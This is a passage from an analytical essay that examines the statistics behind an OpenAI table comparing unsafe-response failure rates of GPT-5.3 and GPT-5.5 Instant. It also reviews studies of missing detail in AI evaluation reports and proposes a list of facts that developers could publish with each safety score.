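The table passes the first check because OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test, which requires both models to answer the same items. It also passes the fourth, but OpenAI reports results for the latest versions of the older models, so the GPT-5.3 column may not describe the model that users first received.

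OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that it adds in ChatGPT, including one against graphic erotic content, so the results describe the models rather than ChatGPT. The card doesn't identify the grader. A reader can reasonably assume that OpenAI used the same grader for all four columns, but not that it used the same one in earlier cards.

After the earlier cards, OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". Renaming changed only the label, so the gore series can continue from the old violence results. Nobody outside OpenAI can combine the old harassment and hate results without knowing how many items each category had, so the hate series can't continue past the merger.

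The sixth check fails because the table contains no item counts or weights. The rise from 9.9% to 14.3% mentioned earlier is an unweighted average of the eight rows, and gore accounts for nearly half of it. Without gore, the mean failure rate rises from 9.4% to 12.1%.

Equal weighting is arbitrary here. If OpenAI had kept hate and harassment separate and both had changed by 7.7 points, the mean failure rate would have risen by 4.8 points instead of 4.4 on the same responses. Depending on the weights, the overall change could range from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 16.4. It would be a fall if the two illicit categories made up more than about 77% of the mix, with equal weights within that pair and within the other six categories. Weighting by traffic, severity or number of items would give different answers, and OpenAI doesn't endorse any of these weightings. The table supports the narrower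 claim that GPT-5.5 Instant fails more often than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult prompts about gore and sexual content. If nothing had changed, the probability of two or more false alarms among eight independent tests would be about 6%, so it is unlikely that both significance marks are due to chance.

On the seventh check, OpenAI says that it built the set around its existing models' failures, but it doesn't say which model's failures led to which items. Building the set this way makes the two significant declines more credible, as explained earlier.

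OpenAI calls the other six categories "comparable", meaning only that their differences were not statistically significant. The failure rate on hate rose by 7.7 points and was not marked as significant, while a smaller rise of 5.1 points on sexual content was. Hate probably had fewer items or more disagreements in both directions.

The extremism row shows how small a category can be. GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures, so its results differed from GPT-5.5 Instant's only on items that GPT-5.5 Instant failed. Six such items would have made the difference significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so there were at most five. At a failure rate of 5.7%, the category therefore had at most 88 items. If OpenAI scored each item once, 53 is the only number of items in that range that fits both this rate and GPT-5.2 Instant's score of 0.981, and the rise from 0% to 5.7% consists of three responses.

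Small changes can be evidence of a real change when taken together. The card has two more tables on unsafe responses, one for prompts with images and one for long simulated conversations about mental health. Across all three tables, GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse than GPT-5.3 Instant in 13 of 15 rows. If each row were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The rows overlap in subject, so the real probability is higher, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable mental health responses in its online experiments. Even so, we can't conclude that nothing changed just because each decline is insignificant on its own.

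### What evaluation reports leave out

OpenAI's table is better than most because it includes a paired test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests.

The largest study of reporting is by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, who collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

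- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum response length.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Among 181 groups of results from more than one organization, 94 differed by more than their 5% threshold.

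On 180 pairs that both had reported, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. Reuel and colleagues drew largely on leaderboards and shared databases, so some missing details may exist in documents that their software didn't read. Their threshold also doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the 94 disagreements may be due to chance.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on the most advanced models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. The reports usually described what the evaluators tested (1.25) and the limitations (1.30), but seldom described the evaluators' access to the model (0.35) or how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

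Published code doesn't supply the missing details. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of the code repositories ran without modification. Two teams that repair the same code separately may run different tests under the same name.

Official guidance is only beginning to help. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators always to compare outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. But it mainly covers capability tests, and it excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how a model tends to behave, which include most alignment tests.

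A developer could make an alignment trend checkable by publishing a short list of facts with each new score:

1. The edition of the test, and what changed since the last one.
2. The definition of each category, its number of items and its weight in any total.
3. For each category and each pair of models compared, the number of items that both failed, only the older failed, only the newer failed and neither failed.
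4. The exact version of each model, the date of the run, the settings and the number of runs per item.
5. The grader's version and instructions, with the share of real failures it misses and of safe responses it flags.
6. How the developer selected the items, and which models' failures supplied them.
7. How many categories and comparisons the developer tested, including any left out of the report.

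For the fifth point, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) also recommends reporting the share of outputs that the judge's software could interpret and the rule for disputed cases.

The third point is the most useful because, from those four counts, a reader can calculate both failure rates, run McNemar's test, merge categories and, where the categories are the same, apply any weights. For extremism in OpenAI's table, the counts would apparently be 0, 0, 3 and 50. Reporting the whole comparison between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant this way would take 32 numbers and reveal no test prompts.
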